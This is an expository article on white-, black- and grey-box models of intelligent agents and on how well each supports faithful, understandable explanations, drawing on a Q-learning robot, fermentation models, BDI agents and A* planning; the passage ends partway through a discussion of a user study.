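# White-box, black-box and grey-box models of intelligent agents, and what each can explain to people

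## Agents, models of agents, and explanations

An agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses an action. Delivery robots, chess programs, chatbots that can book flights, foraging birds and shoppers comparing prices are all agents. A model of an agent is a description or program that reproduces or predicts what the agent does. A white-box model is built from a theory of how the agent works, a black-box model is a general-purpose formula fitted to records of its behaviour, and a grey-box model combines the two. People can use these models to explain why an agent acted as it did, and this use has become more pressing as machines take over more decisions. How much anyone can truthfully explain depends on the kind of model, who is asking and what they mean by "why".

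### A robot in six rooms

Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, used a simulated task small enough to follow by hand. A robot starts in room 0 of a six-room floor and has to reach a table in room 5. Two routes lead there, one through the left door and one through the right, and each passes through two rooms. Each of these four rooms also has an exit off the floor. If the robot takes an exit, it cannot come back and the attempt fails. In each room the robot can go through the left door, go through the right door, or stay put.

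The robot's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in each room. The robot acquires this policy through reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions and adjusts its policy in response to a numerical reward. The reward is +1 for reaching the table, −1 for leaving the floor, and 0 otherwise.

The reward arrives only at the end, so it gives the robot little guidance in choosing the first door. For every pair of room and action, the robot therefore keeps a Q-value, an estimate of the future reward that follows from taking that action there. Cruz and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. If the robot makes no further mistakes, the correct Q-value is 1 for the last door before the table, 0.9 for the door before it, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for either door out of room 0. Staying in room 0 for one turn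 wastes a step, which lowers the value to about 0.73. An exit has a value of −1.

The robot has to find these numbers by experience. After each move it corrects the Q-value of the action it has just taken:

new Q = old Q + 0.3 × (reward + 0.9 × Q of the next action − old Q)

The 0.3 sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose every Q-value starts at zero and the robot reaches the table by the same route three times in a row. Each success spreads value one room further back from the table. After the first trip, the last door has a value of 0.3 and the earlier doors are still at zero. On the second trip, the last door rises to 0.51 and the door before it rises to 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.081. On the third trip, the door out of room 0 rises above zero for the first time, to about 0.02.

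Cruz and colleagues used a softmax rule to turn Q-values into actions, which favours actions with higher Q-values but leaves the others some chance. The two doors out of room 0 have equal Q-values in the ideal numbers above, so with the paper's settings the robot would take each door about 37% of the time and stay put the rest. Staying put delays the reward, so the Q-values the robot actually learns settle somewhat below the ideal ones.

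Six rooms and three actions make eighteen Q-values, which fit in a small table. A robot that steers by camera encounters too many different images for a table, so its designers will usually use a neural network instead. The network is a large formula that turns an image into Q-values using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the network's general design, the learning method and the training environment, but typically not the weights. Developers can print out every weight and still not know how the network arrives at an action.

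### Two things called modelling

"Modelling the robot" can mean building the procedure it uses to make decisions. The Q-values and the softmax rule are a model in this sense, so changing a Q-value changes how the robot behaves.

It can also mean describing an existing robot from the outside. A cleaner who has watched a few hundred attempts but never seen the program might note that from the first room the robot goes left about as often as right, sometimes lingers, and almost never walks out through an exit. Her notes are also a model, and they may predict the robot's behaviour fairly well, but crossing out a line would not change what the robot does.

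The difference matters because different procedures can produce the same behaviour. A programmer could have given the robot a floor plan and made it choose randomly between equally short routes and pause occasionally, and the cleaner's notes would be the same. Zednik therefore separates what a system does, which a table of inputs and outputs can describe, from how it does it.

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, express a similar distinction in notation. They write L for the algorithm the agent runs, I for a representation of the algorithm's logic, and E for the understanding a person gets from I. They reserve "transparent" for cases where I matches L and the person can readily follow it. Some agents meet both conditions. For example, if the robot's whole policy were "always take the right door", printing that rule would describe the robot exactly.

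Scientists who model a shopper or a bird have only descriptions from the outside, even when their theory is about what goes on inside. Nobody programmed the shopper or the bird, so there is no program to compare the theory with.

### What people mean by "why"

"Why did it do that?" can mean several things. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two senses of "why", "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them that way.

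If someone asked how come the robot took the right door, a developer would cite the Q-values at that moment and the earlier attempts that produced them. Early in training, the robot tended to go right in one experiment by Cruz and colleagues and left in another, because of the route it had happened to explore first. If someone asked what the robot took the right door for, the developer would mention the table or, more strictly, the reward for reaching it.

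Miller argues that people usually ask why something happened rather than something else, and he calls that alternative the foil. Some philosophers he cites disagree, holding that plain curiosity can prompt a question with no foil. The answer depends on the foil. The robot took the right door rather than staying put because waiting delays the reward, which makes staying worth 0.73 against 0.81 for the right door. The Q-values can't explain why it chose the right door rather than the left, since they are equal for the two doors. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) restates the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that a contrastive answer should cite a cause that is present in the history of what happened and absent from the history of the foil. Between the two doors, the only such cause is the random draw, so any better reason would have to be invented.

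Sometimes the person mainly wants a forecast. Miller reports the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people look for explanations in order to build a stable picture they can use for prediction and control. The cleaner's notebook serves that purpose, but "it went right because it goes right about half the time" is an unsatisfying answer to "why". Miller concludes that statistical generalisations leave people unsatisfied unless a cause comes with them.

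Questions about agents also differ in scale. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys of explanation methods for reinforcement learning and sorted the papers by what they set out to explain. They counted 192 on an agent's whole policy and 105 on single actions, but only 17 on how the policy developed, 11 on the course of one attempt, and three on what the agent is optimising. Researchers in this literature have therefore mostly neglected the "what for?" question. Rachum and colleagues also argue for a missing category, the recurring pattern. Their example is a music recommender that answers 10% of requests with the same song, where the repetition needs explaining but no single playing does. Likewise, an agent that went through the right door ninety times in a hundred would call for an explanation, even though a single trip would call for little comment.

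The explanation needed also depends on who is asking. In Zednik's account, a system is opaque only relative to a particular person who lacks the knowledge they need. Suppose the robot walks out through an exit. Its developer needs to know which Q-value or line of code to fix. Someone waiting at the table needs to know whether to rely on the robot tomorrow. An investigator needs records, not just a plausible story, to reconstruct the event. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, along with settings that allow a re-run, such as the software version and random seed. They look for causes in the system's design and training, the circumstances at the time, and the agent's resulting error. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the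 IEEE 7001 standard defines separate levels of transparency for five groups of people.

This can be overdone. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 users, builders and policymakers about generative AI and found that the three groups wanted largely the same things from transparency, with privacy and reliability high on the list. Builders cared more about how the system works. The groups differed more in how well they felt served, with 28% of users and 53% of builders saying that current practice reflected their needs very well. Users' priorities also changed with the task. When they had to pick the three most useful features, 12% chose a statement of the system's limits for a low-stakes query, and 44% did for a health query. For the low-stakes query, all three groups most often picked sources, plain-language explanations and indications of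 how confident the system was. The survey covered generative AI tools, not robots, so it applies only indirectly to the six rooms. Still, it suggests that a job title is a rough guide to what someone needs, and that one should also ask what the person is about to do with the answer.

### Three tests of an explanation

**Is it faithful?** A faithful explanation names what actually produced the behaviour. Rosenfeld and Richardson contrast it with a justification, which argues that the decision was a good one and need not reflect how the agent reached it. The explanation "It went right because its floor plan shows a short route that way" is unfaithful because the robot has no floor plan. It is still easy to follow, and anybody who believes it will correctly expect the robot to head for room 5. The mistake comes to light when someone moves the table to another room and edits the plan they suppose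 the robot to have, because the robot will keep going to room 5 until new rewards have changed its Q-values. People can't tell from the wording whether an explanation is faithful; somebody has to compare it with the mechanism.

**Can this person understand it?** The explanation "It went right because a softmax draw over Q-values of 0.81, 0.81 and 0.73 came out that way" is faithful, and a developer could work with it, but a visitor could not. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) treats understanding as a matter of degree that depends on what the listener already knows. It also distinguishes functional understanding (flipping the switch lights the bulb) from structural understanding (the switch closes a circuit, and current heats the filament). Most visitors need only functional understanding. A practical check is whether the person can answer questions about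 the robot's behaviour after hearing the explanation.

**Does it help them predict or correct the agent?** "It went right because that door leads towards the table" is true and clear, but it doesn't help the visitor predict the next trip, because the left door leads towards the table as well. "Both doors were equally good, and it picked one at random" is a better explanation because it matches the mechanism, the visitor can follow it, and they can use it to predict that the agent will take the left door about as often as the right.

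Researchers can measure this kind of usefulness. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose asking people to predict an agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or say what change in the situation would have altered its choice. None of these tests is perfect (for example, people may guess the next action without any explanation), but the answers can be marked right or wrong, unlike satisfaction ratings.

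In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pursue four different goals in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, one of them to lose a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify the goal from an explanation. Guessing would give 25%. People who saw a video of the agent in a similar situation during training got 53.0% right. A forecast of upcoming rewards gave 34.9%, a verbal description of the next action 28.7%, and a picture highlighting the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent 22.5%. Yet participants rated their understanding almost as highly with the verbal description (3.50 out of 5) as with the video (3.56), even though the description left them close to guessing.

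Placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no usable content, can also please people. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), users reported satisfaction with these explanations, but satisfaction was only weakly related to test performance. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that people could act on significantly raised their scores, but survey ratings showed no significant difference between those explanations, placebic ones and no explanation.

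Ratings of explanations and their usefulness sometimes rise together. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants had to work out what had caused an agent's problem. In the easiest of three scenarios, 86% of those with explanations succeeded, compared with 33% of those without. In the hardest, the figures were 27% and 3%. The people who received explanations were also more satisfied with them, but a researcher with only the satisfaction scores could not have distinguished this result from a placebo effect.

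## What white-box, black-box and grey-box mean

Engineers used these terms for machines and chemical plants before anyone applied them to agents. In the 1961 edition of his book *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener called a system a black box if its internal structure was unknown, and a white box if somebody had built it to a known plan. Process engineers, who design and run plants that make products such as fuel, beer and vaccines, also apply the terms to models. Their definitions are fairly precise, and at least some writers on agents have borrowed from them.

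### Choosing a structure and fitting it

*An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models* (Boos, Mälzer and colleagues, 2025) follows the control engineer Lennart Ljung in defining the colours by the two steps of building any model. The modeller first chooses a structure, which is a family of formulas with some unspecified numbers called parameters, and then fits the parameters to measurements. The structure is a function M that takes an input x, a time t and parameters θ and returns a prediction z. Fitting means searching for the θ that minimises a loss L, which measures how far the predictions z are from the observations y.

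A water tank makes a simple example. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) models one from the conservation of mass. The volume of water V changes by whatever flows in, Q₁, minus whatever flows out, Q₂:

dV/dt = Q₁ − Q₂

Here dV/dt is the rate at which V changes. If the tank has straight walls, V is the floor area times the water level, so the same equation predicts the level. The engineer has chosen the equation's structure without taking any measurements. The floor area is still unknown, but the engineer can find it with a tape measure.

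In a white-box model, theory supplies the structure, fitting plays a minor role, and the parameters usually stand for something physical. In a black-box model, the modeller picks a general-purpose structure, such as a neural network, and fitting it to data determines nearly everything the model does. The same structure could be fitted to an unrelated subject, such as house prices. In a grey-box model, theory fixes part of the structure and data supply the rest.

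All three kinds of model can use data, even white-box models. Black-box models also involve human choices, because somebody chose the network and decided which measurements to feed it.

### Yeast in a tank

Suppose a brewer grows yeast in a tank and slowly pumps in sugar solution. Engineers call this a fed-batch fermentation. The tank holds V litres with X grams of cells per litre, and the pump adds F litres an hour. The cells multiply, and the incoming liquid dilutes them:

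dX/dt = μX − (F/V)X

The symbol μ is the specific growth rate, the grams of new cells that each gram of cells produces in an hour. The sugar concentration S has a balance of its own:

dS/dt = (F/V)(S_in − S) − kμX

S_in is the concentration of sugar in the feed, and k is the number of grams of sugar the yeast uses for each gram of new cells. These equations only track the amounts of sugar and cells, so they would hold for any microbe that stays in the tank, doesn't die and uses sugar only to grow.

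The growth rate, μ, is much harder to determine. *A comparative study of physics-informed neural network models for learning unknown dynamics* (2019) describes it as very difficult to model because it depends on the changing state of the reactor. A grey-box modeller therefore uses a neural network to estimate μ from the current X, S and V. The balance equations then use this estimate to calculate how X, S and V change.

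Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, with 2 grams of cells and 5 grams of sugar per litre. The feed runs at 1 litre an hour and carries 20 grams of sugar per litre, and k is 2. If the network outputs 0.3 for μ, growth adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 grams of cells per litre per hour and dilution removes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the cell concentration rises at 0.4 grams per litre per hour and reaches about 2.04 grams per litre after six minutes. The feed raises the sugar concentration by 0.1 × (20 − 5) = 1.5 grams per litre per hour and the cells consume 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, a net gain of 0.3.

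The brewer can't measure μ directly, so the network has no correct answers to learn from and has to be trained indirectly. If a sample after six minutes contains 2.05 grams of cells per litre instead of the predicted 2.04, the concentration rose at 0.5 an hour, and the balance equation implies a growth rate of (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35. Training shifts the network's weights so that its output in that situation moves from 0.3 towards 0.35. In practice, a gap of 0.01 could easily be measurement error, so the brewer would need many samples. Cruz, Acuña and colleagues (2007), in *Indirect Training of Grey-Box Models*, trained a network through the differential equations in this way and used the finished model to estimate a variable in a batch fermentation, with good results. They describe the equations as white boxes and the network as a black box.

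The idea goes back to the early 1990s. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, combined a partial theory of a fed-batch bioreactor with a neural network. Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024), in *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies*, trace current research on such models to that paper.

The brewer could turn the yeast model white by replacing the network with a formula. One candidate is the Haldane formula, which *A comparative study* used as the truth when generating artificial data for its networks:

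μ = μ_max × S / (K + S + S²/Kᵢ)

Growth speeds up as sugar becomes available and slows down when there is too much. Only three parameters, μ_max, K and Kᵢ, are left to estimate. To make the model a black box, the brewer would drop the balances and train one network to predict the next values of X and S from the current ones. The network would have to learn from data that yeast uses up the sugar it eats. Nothing in its structure would prevent it from predicting that cells and sugar will both keep rising after the pump has stopped.

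Modellers may also know from theory which quantities affect which, but not the shape of the relationship. Schweidtmann and colleagues call these two kinds of knowledge structuring knowledge and forming knowledge. *Some of the variables, some of the parameters, some of the times* (2023) gives an example with three microbes. A host species secretes a substance that two other species consume, and those two release a substance that slows the host's growth. In the black-box version, a neural network had to learn the whole system. In the other version, the modellers wrote in the conservation laws and which species feed or inhibit which, so the network had to learn only the three growth rates.

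Partial theory can greatly reduce the data a model needs. In an example by Schweidtmann and colleagues, an outcome y depends on three inputs. If each input has a simple effect and the effects can interact, a black-box modeller needs to test every combination of a high and a low setting, which takes 2³ = 8 experiments. If theory says that the third input multiplies the outcome by x₃/(x₃ + p), where p is a parameter, four experiments are enough. The model should then also work for untested values of x₃, as long as the same mechanism still governs the process. But if the theory is wrong, the formula will bias the model.

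*Partial observations and conservation laws* (2019) compared grey-box and black-box models of a bioreactor on limited training data. The grey-box models tracked the quantities covered by the balance equations more closely. However, the test favored the grey-box models because the training data came from a mechanistic simulation, so the balance equations were correct by construction.

Laboratories also use such models on real cells. Ebrahimian, Schalk and colleagues (2024), in *Seed Train Optimization in Microcarrier-Based Cell Culture Post In Situ Cell Detachment*, grew monkey kidney cells on tiny beads, a step in making some vaccines. They used a neural network with a single hidden layer of three nodes to estimate the growth rate from the concentration of beads, the number of cells per bead and the stirring speed. A growth equation then turned that rate into a cell count. They had 21 runs,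 which is very little data for a neural network that has to learn everything by itself.

### Where white ends, and whether "hybrid" means "grey"

Authors disagree about how much fitting a white-box model can contain. In *Approaches to Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, Ljung calls a model white only if it comes entirely from basic physical laws. He calls a physical model with any unknown parameter values "off-white", the lightest shade of grey. In smoke-grey models, the next shade, the engineer first transforms the data using simple physics, such as squaring a heater's voltage because its heat output depends on the square. Ljung says this should require only high-school physics and take no more than ten minutes. Steel-grey models combine several simple models for different conditions, such as different aircraft speeds and altitudes. If the modeller doesn't know what governs the switching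 between them, the model is a darker shade, slate-grey.

MathWorks' *Linear Grey-Box Models*, part of the documentation for a widely used engineering program, also uses "grey-box" for known equations with unknown parameters, with no neural network required. *Data-driven and Physics Informed Modelling of Chinese Hamster Ovary Cell Bioreactors* (2023) calls a model white even when some of its parameters need calibration, and grey only when part of a rate expression is unknown. The yeast model with Haldane's formula and three unknown parameters is therefore white by the hamster-cell paper's definition, off-white by Ljung's and grey by MathWorks'.

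The hamster-cell paper's line between white and grey models is more useful for explaining things to people. Theory gives a parameter like K its meaning before any data are collected. K reflects how much sugar the yeast needs to grow well, so a brewer who fits it learns something that can be put into words. If a whole relationship comes from data through a network, the individual weights have no such meaning. So it makes sense to call a model white when theory supplies every relationship in it, and grey when data supply at least one.

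Researchers also disagree about whether "hybrid" means the same as "grey-box". Rajulapati, Chinta and colleagues, in *Integration of machine learning and first principles models*, treat the terms as synonyms, as does *Bridging data and theory*, a review of models for making drug crystals. Schweidtmann and colleagues write that process engineers tend to say "hybrid" and control engineers "grey-box", but they define grey-box more broadly. In their account, a hybrid model must combine a part whose parameters have physical meaning with one whose parameters have none, usually a neural network. A model that adds an experimentally derived formula to first-principles equations is grey-box but not hybrid.

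The yeast model may be white-box or grey-box, depending on the definition. *A Fermentation State Marker Rule Design Task in Metabolic Engineering* classes mechanistic models as white-box, including their equations that relate growth to sugar. Schweidtmann and colleagues would call the model grey-box if its growth formula merely fits the measurements and doesn't follow from theory. Many models are grey-box by that standard, since engineers typically mix first principles with experimentally derived components, according to *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice*. Ljung uses "hybrid" to mean a model that switches between modes. Using it as a synonym for "grey-box" does little harm if the modeller also says whether the data supplied a number or a whole relationship.

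### How the words reached agents

In one sentence of their paper on the six-room robot, Cruz and colleagues list three ways to model intelligent agents: phenomenological (white-box), empirical (black-box) and hybrid (grey-box) models. The two papers they cite for this are *Indirect Training of Grey-Box Models*, whose first author is apparently the same Francisco Cruz, and one that applies a grey-box neural model to a chemical process. The sentence therefore extends the terms to agents by analogy with systems like the tank.

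The analogy works reasonably well for someone modelling the six-room robot from outside. A white-box modeller would assume the robot uses Q-values and a softmax rule, and fit only a few numbers, such as the learning rate. A black-box modeller would train a network on a log of rooms and doors to predict the next door. A grey-box modeller might keep the softmax rule and use a network to compute the Q-values.

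However, the theory is less secure for agents than it was for the tank, because yeast must conserve mass but a shopper or a bird need not have Q-values. The warning from Schweidtmann and colleagues about biased models therefore applies more strongly to agents, especially living ones, which have no program to check the theory against.

### Two meanings of "phenomenological"

A philosopher may well read Cruz and colleagues' phrase "phenomenological (white-box)" as a mistake, because one common meaning of "phenomenological" is close to the opposite of white-box. By that definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, a phenomenological model represents only the observable properties of its target and doesn't postulate hidden mechanisms. The philosopher Mario Bunge, who worked out a general theory of black boxes in 1963, described the black-box approach as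 external or phenomenological. Some scientists also use the word this way. *A white-box model of S-shaped and double S-shaped single-species population growth*, an ecology paper, calls black-box models "phenomenological" and completely non-mechanistic.

Process engineers generally use "phenomenological model" to mean a model built from first principles. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French reference work for engineers, describes the phenomenological approach to process modelling as based on fundamentals. *Indirect Training of Grey-Box Models* calls its differential equations "the phenomenological model" and contrasts them with the neural network. *Modelling Volume Change and Deformation in Food Products/Processes* lists phenomenological models separately from empirical ones, which it equates with black boxes.

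The two uses probably grew out of different ideas of what the phenomena are. Process engineers mean what happens inside the tank, such as reaction, mixing and heat flow, which a phenomenological model describes with equations, while philosophers mean what an observer can see from outside. In the six-room example, the Q-values and the softmax rule form a phenomenological model in the engineers' sense, and the cleaner's notes form one in the philosophers' sense.

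Neither group uses "phenomenological" entirely consistently. *Partial observations and conservation laws* is about bioreactors, yet it uses the word for approximate formulas that stand in for an unknown rate law. The philosopher Ernan McMullin defined phenomenological models as independent of theory, which is too strong according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its counterexample is the liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus, which takes surface tension from the theory of fluids and charge from electrodynamics. Readers can look for the intended meaning in what an author contrasts the word with. Cruz and colleagues contrast it with "empirical", so they are using it as process engineers do.

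### Three questions behind the colours

So far the colours have indicated whether a model's structure came from theory or from data. Many authors use them for other purposes. Boos and colleagues observe that, as machine learning spread, the distinction between white and black shifted from where a model's knowledge comes from to whether people can explain its decisions. *Bridging data and theory* uses both meanings within a few lines, first sorting models into colours by transparency and interpretability, then describing white-box models as grounded in theory and black-box models as driven by data. *Artificial intelligence in bioanalytics* reports that people commonly sort models by transparency, but argues that the colours are more useful as names for different ways of producing knowledge.

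"Transparency" can mean that a model is inspectable or that it is understandable. A model is inspectable if an observer can look at its parts, and understandable if a given person can follow it well enough to answer questions about the behaviour. Someone may inspect a model without understanding it, or be denied access by the owner of a model they could understand.

Boos and colleagues try to bring order to this with a chart that has two axes. The vertical axis runs from models that owe most to the choice of structure, at the top, to models that owe most to fitting, at the bottom. The horizontal axis runs from simple to complex. The chart has four quadrants:

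- A true white-box model is theory-based and simple. Their example is Hooke's law, which says that the force in a spring grows in proportion to how far someone stretches it.
- A "human-grey" model is theory-based and complex. Their example is the finite element method, which divides an object into many small pieces and solves physical equations for all of them together.
- A "data-grey" model is fitted to data and simple, like a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm has derived from examples.
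- A true black-box model is fitted to data and complex, like a deep neural network.

The chart is useful because it separates two ways of improving a black box, and achieving one doesn't necessarily achieve the other. Adding physical laws to a neural network moves it up towards human-grey, while making its decisions easier to follow moves it sideways towards data-grey.

Boos and colleagues say that the chart's vertical axis also reflects interpretability, which would make every fitted model hard to interpret. Yet they describe data-grey models, which sit at the bottom, as no less transparent than white ones. The chart makes more sense if the vertical axis shows only origin and the horizontal one shows difficulty. Their "grey" also differs from the grey of the yeast model. A finite element simulation can be human-grey simply because it is large, even if no part of it was learned from data.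 The chart also doesn't show whether anyone is allowed to look inside a model.

### Levels of access

An observer can have different levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, the observer can run the agent in any situation and record what it does, but can't see how it works inside. With white-box access, the observer can also follow the agent's algorithm. At a third level, the observer also has correct labels for the algorithm's parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". Full knowledge at one level doesn't settle the next, because different algorithms can produce the same behaviour and different labels can fit the same algorithm.

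The difference between an algorithm and its labels is easy to miss because programmers usually choose helpful names. If every name in the six-room robot's program were replaced with a random string, an engineer could still run the program line by line. She would find a table of eighteen numbers and see the program adjust one of them after each move, but she would have to work out that the numbers estimate future reward.

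A researcher may not be able to tell from an agent's wiring alone which part of the program represents its preferences. Suppose the agent's observations feed into two modules, and both feed into a third that selects the action. She could label one module "beliefs" and the other "preferences", or the reverse, and the diagram would fit either way. To choose between the labels, she needs assumptions about what the words mean, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. There might also be no part that deserves the label "preferences", which could instead be a summary that onlookers compute from several parts. Anyone who says what a robot "wants" is relying on a labelling like this, even if they have the complete code.

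Some authors use the colours to describe a person's access to a model rather than the model itself. In software testing, a black-box tester checks a program's outputs without consulting the code, even if it is available. *Grey-Box Techniques* applies the term "grey-box" to methods that explain a network using its internal activations, the numbers that its nodes produce for a given input. One such method replaces the last stages of the network with a more readable model. The result might resemble a doctor's explanation that a patch of skin is worrying because it is dark and irregular. The final step is explicit, even if "irregular" is hard to define. The original network is still learned from data, and "grey" describes only how much of its inside the method uses.

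### Four hard cases

The three questions can have different answers for the same agent. One example is a robot vacuum cleaner that follows a small decision tree learned from past cleaning runs. Another is a flood-gate controller that simulates an entire river in fine detail before it moves a gate. A third is a shop's pricing program, which follows a page of rules that its owner wrote and keeps secret. A fourth is a game-playing neural network whose developer has published all the weights.

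| Agent | Where did the structure come from? | Can an outsider inspect it? | Could a person follow it? | Quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner with a small learned tree | Data | Yes, if the maker releases the tree | Yes | Data-grey |
| Flood-gate controller with a vast simulation | Theory | Yes, if the operator releases the code | Each equation, but hardly the whole calculation | Human-grey |
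| Pricing program with secret rules | Its author's ideas about pricing | No | Yes, if they could see it | True white-box |
| Game player with published weights | Data | Yes | Not from the weights alone | True black-box |

Boos and colleagues themselves place decision trees, finite element simulations and deep networks in the quadrants. The secret rules belong in the white quadrant because they are simple and hand-written, although a customer learns no more from them than from a black box.

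The answers in the table can change with a model's size. A tree with ten questions fits on a page, but one with fifty thousand is too big for anyone to hold in mind. Boos and colleagues class linear regression, a method that adds up weighted inputs, as white-box because it is easy to interpret, but they think it can become more black-box as the data grow. A small enough neural network, on the other hand, may be easy to understand. If the network in the yeast model took in only the sugar concentration, the brewer could plot its output as a single curve and see where extra sugar stops helping, without reading any of the weights.

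A customer who wants to know why a price rose and a player who wants to know why the network moved its knight both lack an explanation, but they need different remedies. The shop owner could explain the price faithfully in one sentence, so the customer needs a disclosure rule rather than better research methods. The game developer has already disclosed everything, so the player needs a method for working out the reasons for a move from the network's weights. People who study language models with published weights face the same difficulty. Residents downstream of the flood gate need a shorter account of a calculation that is open to inspection and rests on sound physics but is too long for anyone to follow.

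## White-box models: explanations taken from the mechanism

When every part of a model has a meaning defined by theory, people can explain an action by listing the parts that produced it. The list is faithful if it comes from the agent's own decision procedure, but only a hypothesis if the model describes the agent from outside.

### Beliefs, goals and plans

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent explicitly stores beliefs (statements about its surroundings), goals and a library of plans. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes a kitchen robot of this kind. Each of its plans has a trigger, some conditions and a list of steps. When an event matches a plan's trigger and the robot's beliefs satisfy the conditions, the robot adopts the plan as an intention. A step can call another plan, so one intention can contain another.

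Suppose someone asks the robot to move the used cups from the table to the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table but drives to the dishwasher first. It believes the dishwasher door is closed, and it can't open the door while holding cups, so it has adopted a plan to open it. To explain this, the algorithm by Wang and colleagues collects the conditions behind the current plans and finds the next step that will change one of those conditions. The resulting explanation is that the door is closed and the robot is on its way to open it.

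Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives fuller rules, using an agent that fetches coffee. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and the agent needs a staff card to get it, either its own or a colleague's. Better coffee is available in Ann's office if Ann is there, and good but expensive coffee at a shop. The agent picks up its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. If someone asks why it picked up its own card, the rules build the answer in four steps:

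1. Find the goal that the action served, which was to get kitchen coffee. The rules leave out the broader goal of getting coffee because it is less informative.
2. Find the conditions that made the action possible. The agent had its own card, and a staff card was available.
3. Find the alternatives that were unavailable, and state which condition failed. Ann was not in her office.
4. Find the alternatives that were available, and record each one as less preferred. The agent preferred its own card to the colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

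That makes six reasons for picking up a card. If the person asks why the agent took its own card rather than the colleague's, the rules remove the reasons that aren't relevant to that choice. The two that remain are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

The explanation also has to match what the agent actually did. According to Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, BDI agents typically log their past mental states and actions, and an explanation program can pick out the relevant entries. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues argue in *AgentSpeaX* that explanations should come from such a record because the plan library only describes what the agent ought to do. They attach a time to every reason. If a cleaning robot picks up rubbish, for example, its explanation cites its belief at that moment that there was rubbish at its location,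 not a belief from an earlier round.

### A planner at a tie

Now suppose the six-room robot has a floor plan instead of Q-values and finds its route with A*, a standard search method. For each room the search reaches, A* adds the number of doors passed so far, g, to an estimate of the number remaining, h. It then continues from the room with the lowest total, f = g + h. In this example, h is never higher than the true number of doors remaining.

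On the floor designed by Cruz and colleagues, the left door leads to room 1 and the right door to room 2. Each room is one door from the start, with an estimated two doors to go, so both have f = 1 + 2 = 3. The program needs another rule to choose between them. Fukunaga (2026) points out in *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* that a complete A* algorithm has to include such rules. A common choice is to prefer the smaller h, then settle any remaining tie by the order in which options entered the program's list, or at random. Both rooms have h = 2, so if the program lists the right door first and takes the earliest entry, the robot goes right.

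The search then follows the right-hand route to the table and never continues from room 1, so it shows that the left route can't be shorter, but not that the two are equal. A faithful answer to "why right rather than left?" would be "No route through the left door could be shorter, and the right door comes first in the list."

To check whether the routes tie, a developer could use the method in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021), which adds the user's alternative to the problem as a constraint, plans again and compares the two plans. When the robot has to leave by the left door, the planner finds another route with three doors. The user learns that the left door would have been just as good, but not why the robot went right. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can't directly answer questions about the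 planning process, and the tie-breaking rule is part of that process. But the explanations cover most of what people ask. When 15 participants asked 168 questions about three planning scenarios, about 90% contrasted a particular decision with an alternative.

The answer about list order is faithful, but it will probably disappoint anyone who expected the right door to have some advantage. Asking why the program uses that rule won't produce a much better reason. Fukunaga compared nine standard tie-breaking strategies and proved that, for any two of them, each needs less searching than the other on some problems.

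To explain a tie faithfully, the program has to record both the tie and the rule that broke it. Step 4 of the coffee agent's rules would automatically give a reason that sounds better but is false. Because the left door was available and the robot didn't take it, the rules would record a preference for the right door. A visitor who believed this might expect the robot to keep going right even if that route became slightly longer, but it wouldn't. Winikoff also allows for choices in which an agent tries its options in a fixed order, and the rules don't add a preference for these. But if the right door came first, the explanation would include only the fact that the right door was available, which was equally true of the left.

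The disappointing answer is still useful. A visitor who hears it can predict that the robot will take the right-hand door on every trip as long as the map and the program stay the same. The learning robot chose at random, so she could only expect it to take each door about half the time. If the right-hand corridor gets crowded, a developer can swap the two entries in the list to send the robot through the other door without making the route longer.

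### How people judge these explanations

Winikoff tested explanations from BDI agents in an online survey. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent trust ratings. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. For instance, when the robot mixed batter by hand, the full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it had no mixer.

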